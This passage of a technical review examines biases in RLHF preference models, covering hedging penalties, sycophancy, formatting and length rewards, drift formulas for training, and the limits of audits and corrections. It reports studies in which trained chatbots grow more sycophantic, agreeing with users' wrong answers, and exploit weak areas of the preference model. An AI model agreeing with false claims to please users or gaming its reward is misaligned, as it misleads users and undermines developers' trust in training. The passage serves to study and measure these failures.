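A penalty for hedging is a bias when a preference model scores a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one, or when confidence raises the score of a wrong answer. It isn't necessarily a bias when a direct correct answer outscores a hedged correct one.

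Averaged over the five models, accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6 percentage points when that answer was hedged. On multiple-choice school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one in 26.5% of cases. When both answers were wrong, it preferred the hedged one in 0.7% of cases. AllenAI-Llama-8B was a partial exception. It preferred the hedged wrong answer over the direct wrong one in 62.6% of cases on a set of general-knowledge questions.

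These results concern one fixed opening on questions with a single right answer. They don't show how the models would score "melatonin may help some people sleep", where the hedge is part of an accurate claim.

For sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions on which the preference model already scored the correct answer highest, because deferring to the user on other questions might be a reasonable response to uncertainty. They then added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the models sided with the user in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases, where the rule requires 0%.

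Some of these failures may have little to do with agreement. Even when the user suggested the right answer, Skywork-Llama-8B stopped scoring it highest in 10.7% of cases. Adding any sentence to the prompt may change the scores slightly. A neutral sentence would have measured this effect directly, as a harmless paraphrase does for edited answers. For DeBERTa, the two rates are almost equal (63.3% and 60.2%), so whether the user was right made hardly any difference. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a much clearer case of sycophancy. It preferred the user's answer in 99.6% of cases when the user was right and in 58.3% when the user was wrong.

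The rate also depends on the subject. AllenAI-Llama-8B favored agreement with a wrong suggestion in 75.6% of school mathematics cases and 26.5% of cases on the general-knowledge questions. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias by editing the model's internal representations, but couldn't reduce harmful agreement without losing helpful agreement or causing other problems.

A rule about correctness is hard to dispute, since almost nobody wants a chatbot to prefer wrong answers. But the rule applies only to what someone can check, so it can't be used to decide whether bullets make the sleep answer better when both versions give the same advice.

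Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, extend the approach to layout by adopting a stricter rule. They had a language model write answers in Markdown and then strip out only the formatting symbols. Any difference between the scores of the two versions counts as bias:

Δ(x) = r(x, y_Markdown) − r(x, y_plain).

This makes bias very easy to measure but assumes that formatting has no value to the reader. The raters in the counterfactual study would mostly disagree, since they chose the structured version about nine times out of ten. Sun and colleagues make the better argument that formatting can outweigh correctness. On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where style works against the correct answer, Liu and colleagues found that five preference models averaged 52.5% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

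### When people like the trait too

If people like a trait and the preference model rewards it, the model may accurately reflect its raters' preferences and still be unfit for its purpose. Shapira and colleagues distinguish cases by where the reward comes from. If a program awards points for correctness, as a proof checker does, and the points still favour agreement with the user, somebody specified the reward wrongly. A preference model, however, is meant to reproduce raters' choices, so they describe a systematic lean in its scores as "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution".

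By that reasoning, the reward for structured answers is not a defect in the model. Neither is a reward for agreeing with invalid moral claims, if the model learned it from Chatbot Arena votes. A developer who wants a chatbot to correct its users should still object to the second reward, but the mistake was using those votes as the target. Training on more of the same votes would reproduce the reward more precisely. The reward for jargon needs a different remedy, because people reject jargon once they see it in isolation. In that case the model rewards something its raters don't prefer, and comparisons that isolate the trait can help.

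A faithful preference model also gives a reward of the right size. If 89.5% of people would choose the structured version of a typical answer, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a bonus of about 2.1 points. A model that gave 5 points would predict a 99.3% preference, and could let a list make up for a serious mistake. Skew counts only wins, so it can't distinguish the two models. To check whether a model exaggerates a real human preference, an auditor would need to compare the average score difference with the share of individual votes.

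Tests in which style and human choice conflict don't settle this either. Liu and colleagues assembled pairs in which people had chosen against the style that preference models tend to favour. Five models scored the human-chosen answer higher in only 20.3% to 50.7% of these pairs. But suppose 60% of people prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers. A perfectly faithful model would score the longer one higher every time, so it would fail on every pair selected because a person had chosen the shorter one. Low accuracy on such pairs shows that style affects the scores, but not that it affects them more than it affects people's choices.

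Treating a preference that people share as a bias can make a model less faithful to what people prefer. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their preference models against structure, which the models had rewarded about as often as people chose it, and disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. For sycophancy, which the models had favoured slightly less than people did, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Both increases are within the margin of error, but retraining did not bring the models measurably closer to people's preferences in either case.

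## From reward to behaviour

A preference model that rewards bullets affects users only through the chatbot that developers train with it. How much more often that chatbot will use bullets depends on the preference model, on what the base model already writes, and on how strongly training favours high scores. Shapira and colleagues derived formulas that relate these three factors to drift, the change in how often a chatbot shows a trait.

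### How training reweights answers

Reinforcement learning balances the score against a penalty for straying from the base model. For a given prompt, write π_base(y) for the probability that the base model gives answer y, and π(y) for the trained chatbot's probability. Training looks for the π that maximises

E_π[r(y)] − (1/β) E_π[log(π(y)/π_base(y))],

where r is the score and E_π averages over the trained chatbot's answers. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two chatbots behave identically and positive otherwise.

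If the chatbot could take on any probabilities at all, the best choice would be

π_β(y) = π_base(y) · e^{βr(y)} / Z, with Z = E_base[e^{βr}],

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is that the two terms of the objective combine into (1/β) log Z minus 1/β times the KL divergence between π and π_β. Log Z doesn't depend on the trained chatbot, so the only way to improve the objective is to shrink that divergence, and it reaches zero when π equals π_β.

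The ideal trained chatbot therefore gives the same answers as the base model in different proportions. At β = 1, an extra point of score multiplies an answer's likelihood relative to the others by e (about 2.7).

Now let g(y) be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The drift is

E_{π_β}[g] − E_base[g] = Cov_base(g, e^{βr}) / Z.

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to have larger weights e^{βr}. It depends only on the base model's answers and their scores, so in principle an auditor can compute the drift before training.

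For a yes-or-no trait, let p be the share of the base model's answers that have it, m₁ the average of e^{βr} among those answers, and m₀ the average among the rest. Then

drift = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, with Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀.

Put another way, training multiplies the odds of the trait, p/(1 − p), by m₁/m₀.

Under weak pressure the exponentials drop out, because e^{βr} is close to 1 + βr when β is small. That leaves

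drift ≈ β × Cov_base(g, r) = β × p(1 − p) × reward gap.

The middle expression also works for traits measured as numbers. If the standard deviation is 100 words for answer length and 1.5 points for score, and the two correlate at 0.3, then training at β = 0.1 adds about 4.5 words to the average answer.

### The toy model after training

The toy preference model gives 2 points for a complete answer and 0.5 for bullets. Training the first toy chatbot against it at β = 1 has this effect:

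| Kind of answer | Share before | Score | Weight e^r | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, complete | 30% | 2.5 | 12.18 | 68% |
| Bullets, incomplete | 10% | 0.5 | 1.65 | 3% |
| No bullets, complete | 15% | 2 | 7.39 | 21% |
| No bullets, incomplete | 45% | 0 | 1 | 8% |

The share of answers with bullets rises from 40% to 71%, a drift of 31 percentage points. The weak-pressure formula gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.36, or 36 points, which is somewhat too high because β = 1 isn't weak pressure here. At β = 0.1, the weak-pressure formula gives 3.60 points and the exact formula gives 3.64.

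The approximation overshoots at β = 1 partly because the reward gap changes during training. The gap between the trained chatbot's bulleted and plain answers is only about 1 point, down from 1.5, because most of the plain answers are now complete too. Shapira and colleagues show that, at every stage, the rate at which a trait grows as β increases equals its covariance with the score among the chatbot's current answers. An auditor can therefore update the forecast by repeating the measurement partway through training.

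Suppose the developers remove the half point for bullets before training. Bullets still rise from 40% to 60%, because training makes complete answers more common and complete answers are more likely to have bullets. If the developers instead keep the half point and stop rewarding completeness, bullets rise only to 52%. Most of the drift in this example comes from rewarding completeness.

Training has the opposite effect on the second toy chatbot. This chatbot also uses bullets in 40% of its answers, but only 25% of its bulleted answers are complete, compared with 75% of its other answers. Training it against the original preference model lowers the share of answers with bullets to 33%, even though adding bullets to any answer would raise that answer's score by half a point. A study of counterfactual pairs would find that bullets raise scores equally for both chatbots, which could lead an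 auditor to forecast an increase in bullets for both.

The reward gap, measured on the base model's own answers, predicts the early drift. The controlled effect shows how much of that gap comes from the trait itself. A developer who wants to change the outcome needs both measurements, because teaching the preference model to ignore bullet points won't fix a large gap if there is no controlled effect.

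Holding bullets at 40% takes a penalty. Shapira and colleagues prove that subtracting

λ = (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)

from the score of every answer with the trait, whenever that number is positive, stops the trait from increasing while changing the trained chatbot as little as possible. (They propose this for agreement with false beliefs.) For the toy model at β = 1, λ is 1.3 points, far more than the half point that bullets earn. The penalty also costs some completeness:

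| Training at β = 1 | Answers with bullets | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 45% |
| Original scores | 71% | 89% |
| No credit for bullets | 60% | 86% |
| Penalty of 1.3 points for bullets | 40% | 81% |

Whether that trade is worth making depends on how much the developer dislikes bullets.

### Common traits, rare traits and uneven ones

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the answers have the trait and is zero when all or none do. If a trait appears in 1 of every 10,000 answers, is unrelated to everything else in them, and is worth 1 point, training at β = 1 multiplies its odds by e, which raises its frequency to only about 3 in 10,000. Triple spaces between words, which no sampled answer contained, would probably also stay rare. Their measured value was 0.41 points, which would multiply their odds by about 1.5.

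Whether a rare trait stays rare depends on the amount of pressure. Under strong pressure, at β = 10, the ideal formula raises the share of answers with the same 1-point trait from 1 in 10,000 to 69%.

The overall frequency of a trait can also mislead, because the formula applies to each prompt separately. Suppose a chatbot uses bullets in half of its answers. If it chooses at random on every prompt, p(1 − p) is 0.25 for each prompt, and training has plenty of variation to select from. If it always uses bullets for how-to questions, which are half of the prompts, and never for the rest, p(1 − p) is zero for each prompt, and the formula predicts no drift. An auditor needs several answers to each prompt to distinguish these cases.

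### From annotators to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the people who supplied the comparisons. For each pair of base-model answers in which only one has the trait, there are some log-odds that annotators choose that one. If the annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough comparisons, the average of these log-odds equals the reward gap.

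A trait can win most comparisons and still have a negative average log-odds. Suppose that in 95% of pairs annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, but in the other 5%, where the agreement is absurd, they choose it only 1 time in 10,000. They choose agreement in 57% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds is about −0.08, so training under weak pressure would make the chatbot agree slightly less.

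Annotators might favour agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sharing the mistake has the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of datasets is partly consistent with this. Chatbot Arena users, who vote on answers to their own prompts, favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims much more than the paid workers behind HH-RLHF did. Across all types of claim, though, the paid workers favoured agreement slightly more.

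### Best-of-N looks only at ranks

Best-of-N has its own version of the drift formula. Let U(y) be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than y. If ties never occur, then

drift = N × Cov_base(g, U^{N−1}).

An answer with the highest score has U = 1 and becomes N times as likely. An answer with the median score has U = 0.5, so with N = 4 it becomes 4 × 0.5³, or half, as likely. No trait can become more than N times as common, because an answer can only be selected if it is among the N draws. For the trait that appears in 1 of 10,000 answers, best-of-4 can't produce more than 4 in 10,000, however highly the preference model scores it.

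Many answers in the toy model have tied scores, so putting the scores straight into the formula gives an impossible 101% of answers with bullets. Counting directly avoids this. A bulleted, complete answer wins unless none of the four draws is one. The probability of that is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so such an answer wins 76% of the time. A bulleted, incomplete answer wins another 5% of the time. The share of answers with bullets therefore rises from 40% to 81%.

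Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the reward can be almost irrelevant. Cutting the toy model's credit for bullets from 0.5 points to 0.01 would still give 81%, because bullets would still break every tie between equally complete answers. With no credit and ties broken at random, the figure is 62%. Under reinforcement learning at β = 1, a credit of 0.01 would have almost no effect. Real scores vary for many reasons at once, so a tiny bonus would seldom decide the winner as it does here. Even so, audits that report only how often a trait wins have some use, because that measure fits best-of-N better than it fits reinforcement learning.

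### When a few very high scores take over

The weak-pressure formula uses the average score of each group. As β grows, e^{βr} gives increasing weight to the highest scores, so a few answers with very high scores can reverse the drift. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a general example.

Suppose every bulleted answer scores 1 point, while 99% of plain answers score 0 and the other 1% score 10, perhaps because they contain something the preference model greatly overvalues. Plain answers then average 0.1, so the reward gap is 0.9 in favour of bullets. If 40% of the base model's answers have bullets, training at β = 0.2 raises this to 43%, which matches the sign of the gap. At β = 1, the share falls to under 1%, because each plain answer that scores 10 has a weight of about 22,000, compared with 2.7 for each bulleted answer.

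Best-of-4 on the same answers raises the share of bullets to 85%. The exceptional answers start at 0.6% of all answers, and best-of-4 can make them at most four times as common. The share of bullets falls below its starting point only when N exceeds about 150. The same preference model can therefore make a trait more common under best-of-N and less common under reinforcement learning, or the reverse. This might partly explain why Sharma and colleagues saw misattributions of poems become less common under best-of-N but more common during Claude 2's training, though the two tests also differed in other ways.

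In this example, an auditor who samples 100 plain answers has a 37% chance of seeing none of the exceptional ones and so getting no warning of the reversal. Reading the highest-scoring answers in each group is an easy precaution. When Shapira and colleagues plotted the scores of agreeing and correcting answers for three prompts, the distributions were skewed to different degrees, so a forecast based on averages could fail in practice too.

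### Testing the prediction on agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts sycophancy on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's reply with "Are you sure?" In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, the researchers gave a chatbot different standing instructions to generate 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three open preference models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

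On most prompts, the preference models gave corrections a higher average score than agreeing answers. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged a reply.

The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N with a different chatbot. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others.

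Some of this success is guaranteed, since the same preference model measured the gap and chose the winners. But the gap was measured on answers written on instruction, half to agree and half to correct, and it still predicted the direction of the effect for answers that another chatbot produced without such instructions. It couldn't have predicted the size of the effect, because that depends on how often that chatbot agrees to begin with.

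The gap here also doesn't isolate the effect of agreement. The instructions may have made the agreeing answers warmer or less hedged, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or sentiment. This matters a great deal for an explanation, but it matters for a forecast only if the chatbot under training doesn't combine agreement with the same style.

They also compared the second chatbot with a ready-made version that had been through reinforcement learning, and the trained version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This can happen even when the gap favours correction on most prompts, because total drift depends on the size of the gap and the room for change on each prompt, so a minority of prompts can outweigh the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the best-of-N results because the researchers did not train this version themselves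 against the preference models they had measured.

### Formatting, from a few hundred pairs to the chatbot

Zhang and colleagues traced a reward for formatting from the preference data to the trained chatbot. After training on data with small numbers of added pairs, their preference models favoured bold text or lists. The model used in the main comparison was trained on data that included 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. It scored the formatted version higher in 83% of test pairs for bold and 80% for lists.

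They started with a Llama chatbot that rarely used bold text and trained it in three ways. The first was direct preference optimisation (DPO) on a fixed set of the chatbot's answers. DPO raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one, without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. The second was DPO in three rounds, with fresh answers from the latest chatbot each time. The third was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The last two rows of the table show public chatbots that other groups trained from the same starting point, using preference models without the added pairs.

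| Chatbot | Answers with bold | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| Public chatbot, DPO in rounds | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| Public chatbot, PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% |

Methods that kept drawing fresh answers amplified formatting more than one-round DPO did. After its first round, on a third of the prompts, the three-round version was already about as biased as the one-round version trained on all of them, so the extra bias came from repetition and not from more data. The formula for the ideal trained model offers an explanation. Each round started from the chatbot produced by the last, so three rounds at a given β reweight answers as much as one round at β/3.

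Zhang and colleagues also ran DPO in rounds against two preference models, one trained with 0.35% added bold pairs and the other with 0.7% added list pairs. They report that formatting became more common over training.

The public chatbots suggest that the added pairs may not explain all of the rise. One of them used more bold text than any of the deliberately biased runs, apparently because ordinary preference data can have the same effect. In a separate experiment with another Llama chatbot, which already used a lot of formatting, bold text and lists became more common even when the preference model's training data contained no formatted answers.

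That preference model had scored the list version higher in only 51% of test pairs, which suggests that list formatting alone had little or no effect on its scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting formatted examples doesn't fully remove the bias. Lists may instead accompany fuller answers, as in the toy model without credit for bullets, and training may have made both more common. The model could also have a small preference for lists that a test of 200 pairs was too small to detect reliably.

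Best-of-N had a smaller effect with the same chatbot. With the preference model biased towards both formats, going from a single answer to the best of 256 raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. If format had varied at random among the answers to every prompt and had dominated the scores, nearly all of the winning answers would have been formatted. So either other qualities usually decided the winner, or format depended mostly on the prompt and varied little among the answers to it.

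### Predicting the quality of a trained chatbot

Most tests of preference models aim to predict how good the trained chatbot will be, not which habits it will have. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a preference model's accuracy on a benchmark and the quality of the chatbot it produces.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured that gap directly by using each of nine preference models to train a copy of the same Llama chatbot. Each copy went through one round of DPO on 8,000 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. Chatbot Arena users then compared the resulting chatbots blind, casting 12,190 votes. The paper compared these votes with results from the tests in its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations.

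The best single predictor of how well a trained chatbot did was the preference model's accuracy at picking the answer that a person had preferred in individual pairs. How well the preference model ranked whole chatbots had almost no relation to the result. Scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with it among these top models. Four of the nine trained chatbots, including the one trained with the largest preference model (340 billion parameters), did slightly worse than the untrained one, but the differences were within the margin of error.

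Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the votes. With only nine chatbots, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also looked at many combinations of measures and subjects, which tends to inflate the best results. The correlation reached 0.80 when they judged each preference model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a chatbot in training can exploit any weak area of the preference model. This is a reason for a trait audit to report the worst topics separately, since an average could hide a strong reward for a trait on one topic.

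Style complicates the use of votes as the target. When the researchers adjusted the votes for style, accuracy on human preferences predicted them slightly less well, while accuracy on questions with verifiable answers predicted them as well as before. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary of the project by Frick, Li and colleagues, also lists a dummy model called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just favours the longer answer. On hard prompts it agreed with people 59.8% of the time, more often than three of the nine preference models used for training. Agreement with people can therefore come largely from favouring longer answers. The study didn't measure how often the trained chatbots showed any particular trait.

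*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also found that accuracy alone isn't enough. Scores on its benchmark correlated strongly with results under best-of-N but were a less simple guide to results under PPO. Chatbots trained by PPO could turn out much worse if the preference model came from a different family of language models, even if it scored well on the benchmark. The drift formulas give one reason to expect some dependence of this kind, because the covariance that drives training is computed over the base model's own answers, while a benchmark uses answers from many chatbots.

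*R-Align* (2026) studies preference models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The accuracy of the verdicts only weakly predicted how well chatbots trained with these models performed. A measure that also considered whether the reasons were sound predicted performance much better, with a correlation of 0.947 on one dataset. A preference model that picks the right answer because of its layout passes an accuracy test, but in training it will also reward wrong answers with the same layout.

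### Where real training departs from the ideal

The formulas assume that a chatbot can adjust the probability of every answer to every prompt independently and that it trains until no further gain is possible, neither of which is true of real chatbots. Shapira and colleagues note that limited capacity and compute constrain the optimisation, and that errors in the preference model may interact with it in ways the formulas omit.

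The nominal β is a poor guide to how far training goes. Zhang and colleagues started PPO with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, which corresponds to β = 100. If bold text had been worth 0.1 points in every answer, the ideal chatbot would have gone from using it in 0.37% of answers to about 99%, but the real one reached 22.7%. Training evidently stopped well short of the ideal solution, so an auditor can trust the formulas more for the direction of drift than for its amount.

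Sampling sets another limit. The ideal chatbot accounts for every possible answer, however unlikely, but a real training run learns only from the answers it samples. In 300,000 samples, a trait with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 appears about 30 times. A trait with a frequency of 1 in 10 million probably never appears, and if it doesn't, its reward has no direct influence on training, even at a β where the formula predicts a large increase.

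Training can also produce behaviour that the formula rules out. Reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero, so a base model that never uses bullets in condolence letters should never start. But all of a chatbot's answers come from the same network weights, so an update that makes bullets more likely in recipes may also make them more likely in letters, even where the preference model would have scored them badly.

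## What a trait audit cannot certify

An audit can measure every trait on its list correctly and still give the wrong idea of what a chatbot will learn. The list may omit something the preference model rewards, and the answers in the audit set may differ from those the chatbot writes during training. If developers remove a reward the audit found, other traits may also change. Preference models built from named parts might avoid some of these problems, but someone would still need to check that each part measures the trait it is named after.

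### Style that nobody can name

People can often recognise a particular chatbot's writing without being able to explain how. A preference model may also respond to that style, but an auditor can't list a trait they have no words for. Fein and colleagues avoided this problem by using the probabilities that language models assign to text.

A language model m gives each token of an answer a probability, based on the prompt and the tokens before it. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities and dividing by the answer's size in bytes gives

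s_m(x, y) = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y).

The result is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the answer is under that model. The divisor is the number of bytes because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

On its own, s_m mostly reflects how ordinary an answer is, since a plain sentence is fairly probable for any language model. Fein and colleagues therefore subtract the median of the same quantity across nine other models:

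Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(x, y) − median of s(x, y) over the other nine.

Suppose one of Alibaba's Qwen models gives a 500-byte answer a natural-log probability of −0.50 per byte, and the median for the other models is −0.52. The difference is only 0.02 per byte, but over 500 bytes it makes the answer about 22,000 times as probable under the Qwen model as the median implies, and in that sense typical of Qwen.

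They calculated this measure for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 4,800 answers to 2,400 prompts from real users. They then computed its rank correlation with scores from the five preference models they had tested for length and hedging. The average absolute correlations were weak, between 0.08 and 0.12, but some individual correlations were much larger. All five preference models tended to give higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The largest of these accounts for about 14% of the variation in score ranks. Answers typical of Llama-2-7B tended to score higher with DeBERTa (0.16) and lower with Skywork-Llama-8B (−0.21).

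Significant correlations remained when the researchers divided by tokens or characters instead of bytes, used a different correlation coefficient, or changed which models were in the comparison group.

A preference model does not always favour the style of the language model it was built from. Skywork-Qwen-8B was built from Qwen3-8B, but its scores correlate at only 0.06 with typicality for that model, compared with 0.17 for a Llama model. Fein and colleagues think the preference data may be responsible, because many of the answers in it come from a few model families. That would fit Verhoeven and colleagues' finding that preference models seem to recognise the chatbots whose answers people liked.

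These are correlations, however, and all five preference models may favour answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because those answers are better. The calculation also pools answers to different prompts, so the arbitrary level of the scores on each prompt could contribute to the correlations. Comparing the two answers to each prompt would remove this effect, but would not show whether the models favour those answers for their quality.

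Fein and colleagues argue that no simple correction can remove this sensitivity, because it is entangled with content and varies by prompt, but one of their own checks leaves open the possibility that a linear correction could work. A simple classifier could partly detect style from the preference models' internal activity, scoring between 0.66 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. After they removed a single direction from that activity, the score fell to about 0.54 in four of the five models. Removing the direction might also remove information about content.

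The best way to account for a style that nobody can describe in a phrase is to include Δs_m in a regression alongside length and bullets, since it is a number computed from a prompt and an answer. Isolating its effect from those of other traits is harder. An auditor could have Qwen paraphrase an answer, but the paraphrase might also be clearer or leave something out. Computing Δs_m also requires token probabilities, which Fein and colleagues didn't have for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the measure covers only the styles of models the auditor thought to include.

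### A measurement belongs to its audit set

Suppose a preference model adds 1 point for every 100 words up to 300 words and subtracts 1 point for every 100 words after that. An auditor whose audit set contains only answers under 300 words will report a reward for length, and an auditor whose answers are all over 300 words will report a penalty. Both measurements are correct, but neither describes how the model treats length in general, because the effect of adding words depends on how long the answer already is.

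Lamparth and colleagues work out an exact example using an invented score that includes a trait and its square. If the answers in the audit set average zero on the trait, a regression gives it a weight of 1. If they average 1.5 standard deviations lower, the weight is −1.4. When a score is an exact weighted sum of the listed traits, the weights are the same on any audit set with enough variation. Real preference models aren't weighted sums of a few traits, so their measured weights change with the answers in the audit set.

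Some rewards for a trait appear only on certain kinds of prompts, such as a reward for list formatting that appears only on how-to questions. Fein and colleagues found a sharper example when they tested whether the order of the options in a question affects the score. They listed the possible answers at the end of each prompt, then moved the correct answer from first place to last. On school mathematics, this changed the accuracy of Skywork-Llama-8B by 24.3 percentage points. On BigBench, a varied set of reasoning tasks, it made no difference.

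The choice of audit set can decide whether a correction seems to have worked. Fein and colleagues found and removed a direction in each preference model's internal activity that separated padded mathematics solutions from concise ones. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had often preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one, then chose the long correct solution in 75.5% of cases, up from 56.2%. But on the varied answers in RewardBench2, the rank correlation between its scores and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44. The correction reduced the model's bias against length on the mathematics problems, but someone who looked only at RewardBench2 might conclude that it had created a bias in favour of length.

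The result of an audit also depends on how the auditor groups the answers. Huang and colleagues published a correction in 2025 that estimates the relation between length and score across a whole collection and subtracts it. When Fein and colleagues applied it to their five preference models, the average absolute correlation between length and score across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation became negative for the four newer models. Best-of-N chooses among answers to a single prompt, so for that use the correction turned a mostly positive relation into a negative one.

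Traits also interact. Suppose bullets and bold text each add 0.5 points to a plain answer, but an answer with both gains only 0.5 because the preference model treats either one as a sign of careful layout. An auditor who adds up their separate effects will predict a gain of 1 point. A combination can also raise the score by more than the sum of its traits' separate effects. Testing every pair among 17 traits takes 136 experiments, and there are 131,072 possible combinations, which is too many to test. Training can reinforce any combination that appears often enough in a chatbot's answers, including untested ones.

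An auditor can reduce these problems by using the base model's own answers to prompts like those in training, and by reporting results separately for each kind of prompt. This is more useful than looking for one representative audit set. The measurement will still go out of date as training changes the answers.

### When a correction changes something else

Developers who learn that their preference model rewards length will probably try to remove that reward. To study the effects of such a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare a chatbot trained against the original preference model with one trained against the corrected version. They ask whether the second chatbot's answers are better or worse, as measured by the true reward, and whether any other spurious trait has become more or less common.

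| True reward | Other spurious traits unchanged | Some other spurious trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They call the failures in the last column *reward bias substitution*. If a length correction makes answers shorter but also more boastful and less accurate, the developers have replaced one bias with another.

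The definition of "contaminated success" is broader than the name suggests, because it covers any change in another spurious trait, including a welcome one. A corrected chatbot that writes less, flatters less and gives better answers would fall into this category, even though most developers would be pleased with that result. Anyone using these categories should therefore report the direction of each change.

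The outcome can also depend on which audit set the developers used to estimate the correction. In the example with a squared trait, the preference model and the base model stay the same, but developers using an audit set with an average of zero subtract a reward for the trait and get harmful substitution, while those using one with an average of −1.5 add a reward and get contaminated success.

### Why scores on the audit set aren't enough

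Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit set alone can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The result applies to accuracy, win rates, correlations, regression weights and any combination of them, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

The proof uses one preference model, one correction and one audit set, with four different base models. A simple version needs only length, stated confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations from the base model's average. The true reward is quality. The preference model's score is

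r = length + confidence + quality,

and the correction deletes the length term.

If the three traits follow a normal distribution, the weak-pressure formula for drift (β times a trait's covariance with the score) is exact at any β. Deleting the length term removes the part of that covariance that comes from length. The corrected chatbot therefore differs from the uncorrected one by

change in a trait = −β × (correlation of that trait with length in the base model's answers).

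With β = 1 and correlations of 0.3, 0 or −0.3, the four base models give four outcomes:

| Longer answers from the base model tend to be | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, equally confident | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| Worse, less confident | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| Better, less confident | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| Better, equally confident | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

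The audit set is a fixed collection of answers, such as a public benchmark, so nothing in it depends on the base model. The original scores, corrected scores, traits and true quality are identical in all four cases, so no statistic calculated from them can distinguish the cases.

In the example, the corrected preference model rewards confidence exactly as much as the original did. Confidence still rises in the middle two rows because longer answers were less confident, so a reward for length had been lowering confidence.

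The theorem assumes that training reaches its ideal solution and that scores and traits are bounded. Normal distributions are unbounded, so the full proof cuts off their extreme tails. The theorem proves that such cases exist, but it doesn't establish how often they occur or that audit scores are usually uninformative.

The theorem also depends on the audit set staying the same while the base model changes. An auditor who uses the base model's own answers can immediately tell the four cases apart by measuring the correlations with length. If the auditor also knew the true quality of those answers, they could in principle weight each answer by e^{βr} and calculate the outcome before training. I think this is the best reply to the theorem, and it makes the result mainly an argument against relying on fixed benchmarks. In practice, the calculation is as fragile as any other forecast from the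 drift formulas.

Rankings also don't capture the scale of the scores, even when the base model is fixed. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. Deleting a term from the score usually changes the spread of the scores, so a correction can make training stronger or weaker without changing accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread before and after a correction.

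A second theorem states that the outcome becomes identifiable once the auditor also has answers from both trained chatbots. This is nearly true by definition, since the quality and traits of those answers define the categories. The auditor must still know the true reward and decide which traits are spurious.

### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for substitution in actual training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The preference model was Skywork-Llama-8B. They subtracted a penalty for length from its score,

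r′ = r − λ × (number of tokens)/100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran the training four times for each value.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Largest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

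Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so an evaluation that used only MMLU would have shown shorter answers with no loss of accuracy. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the base model's level. Since only the penalty varied, and each condition had four runs, there is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

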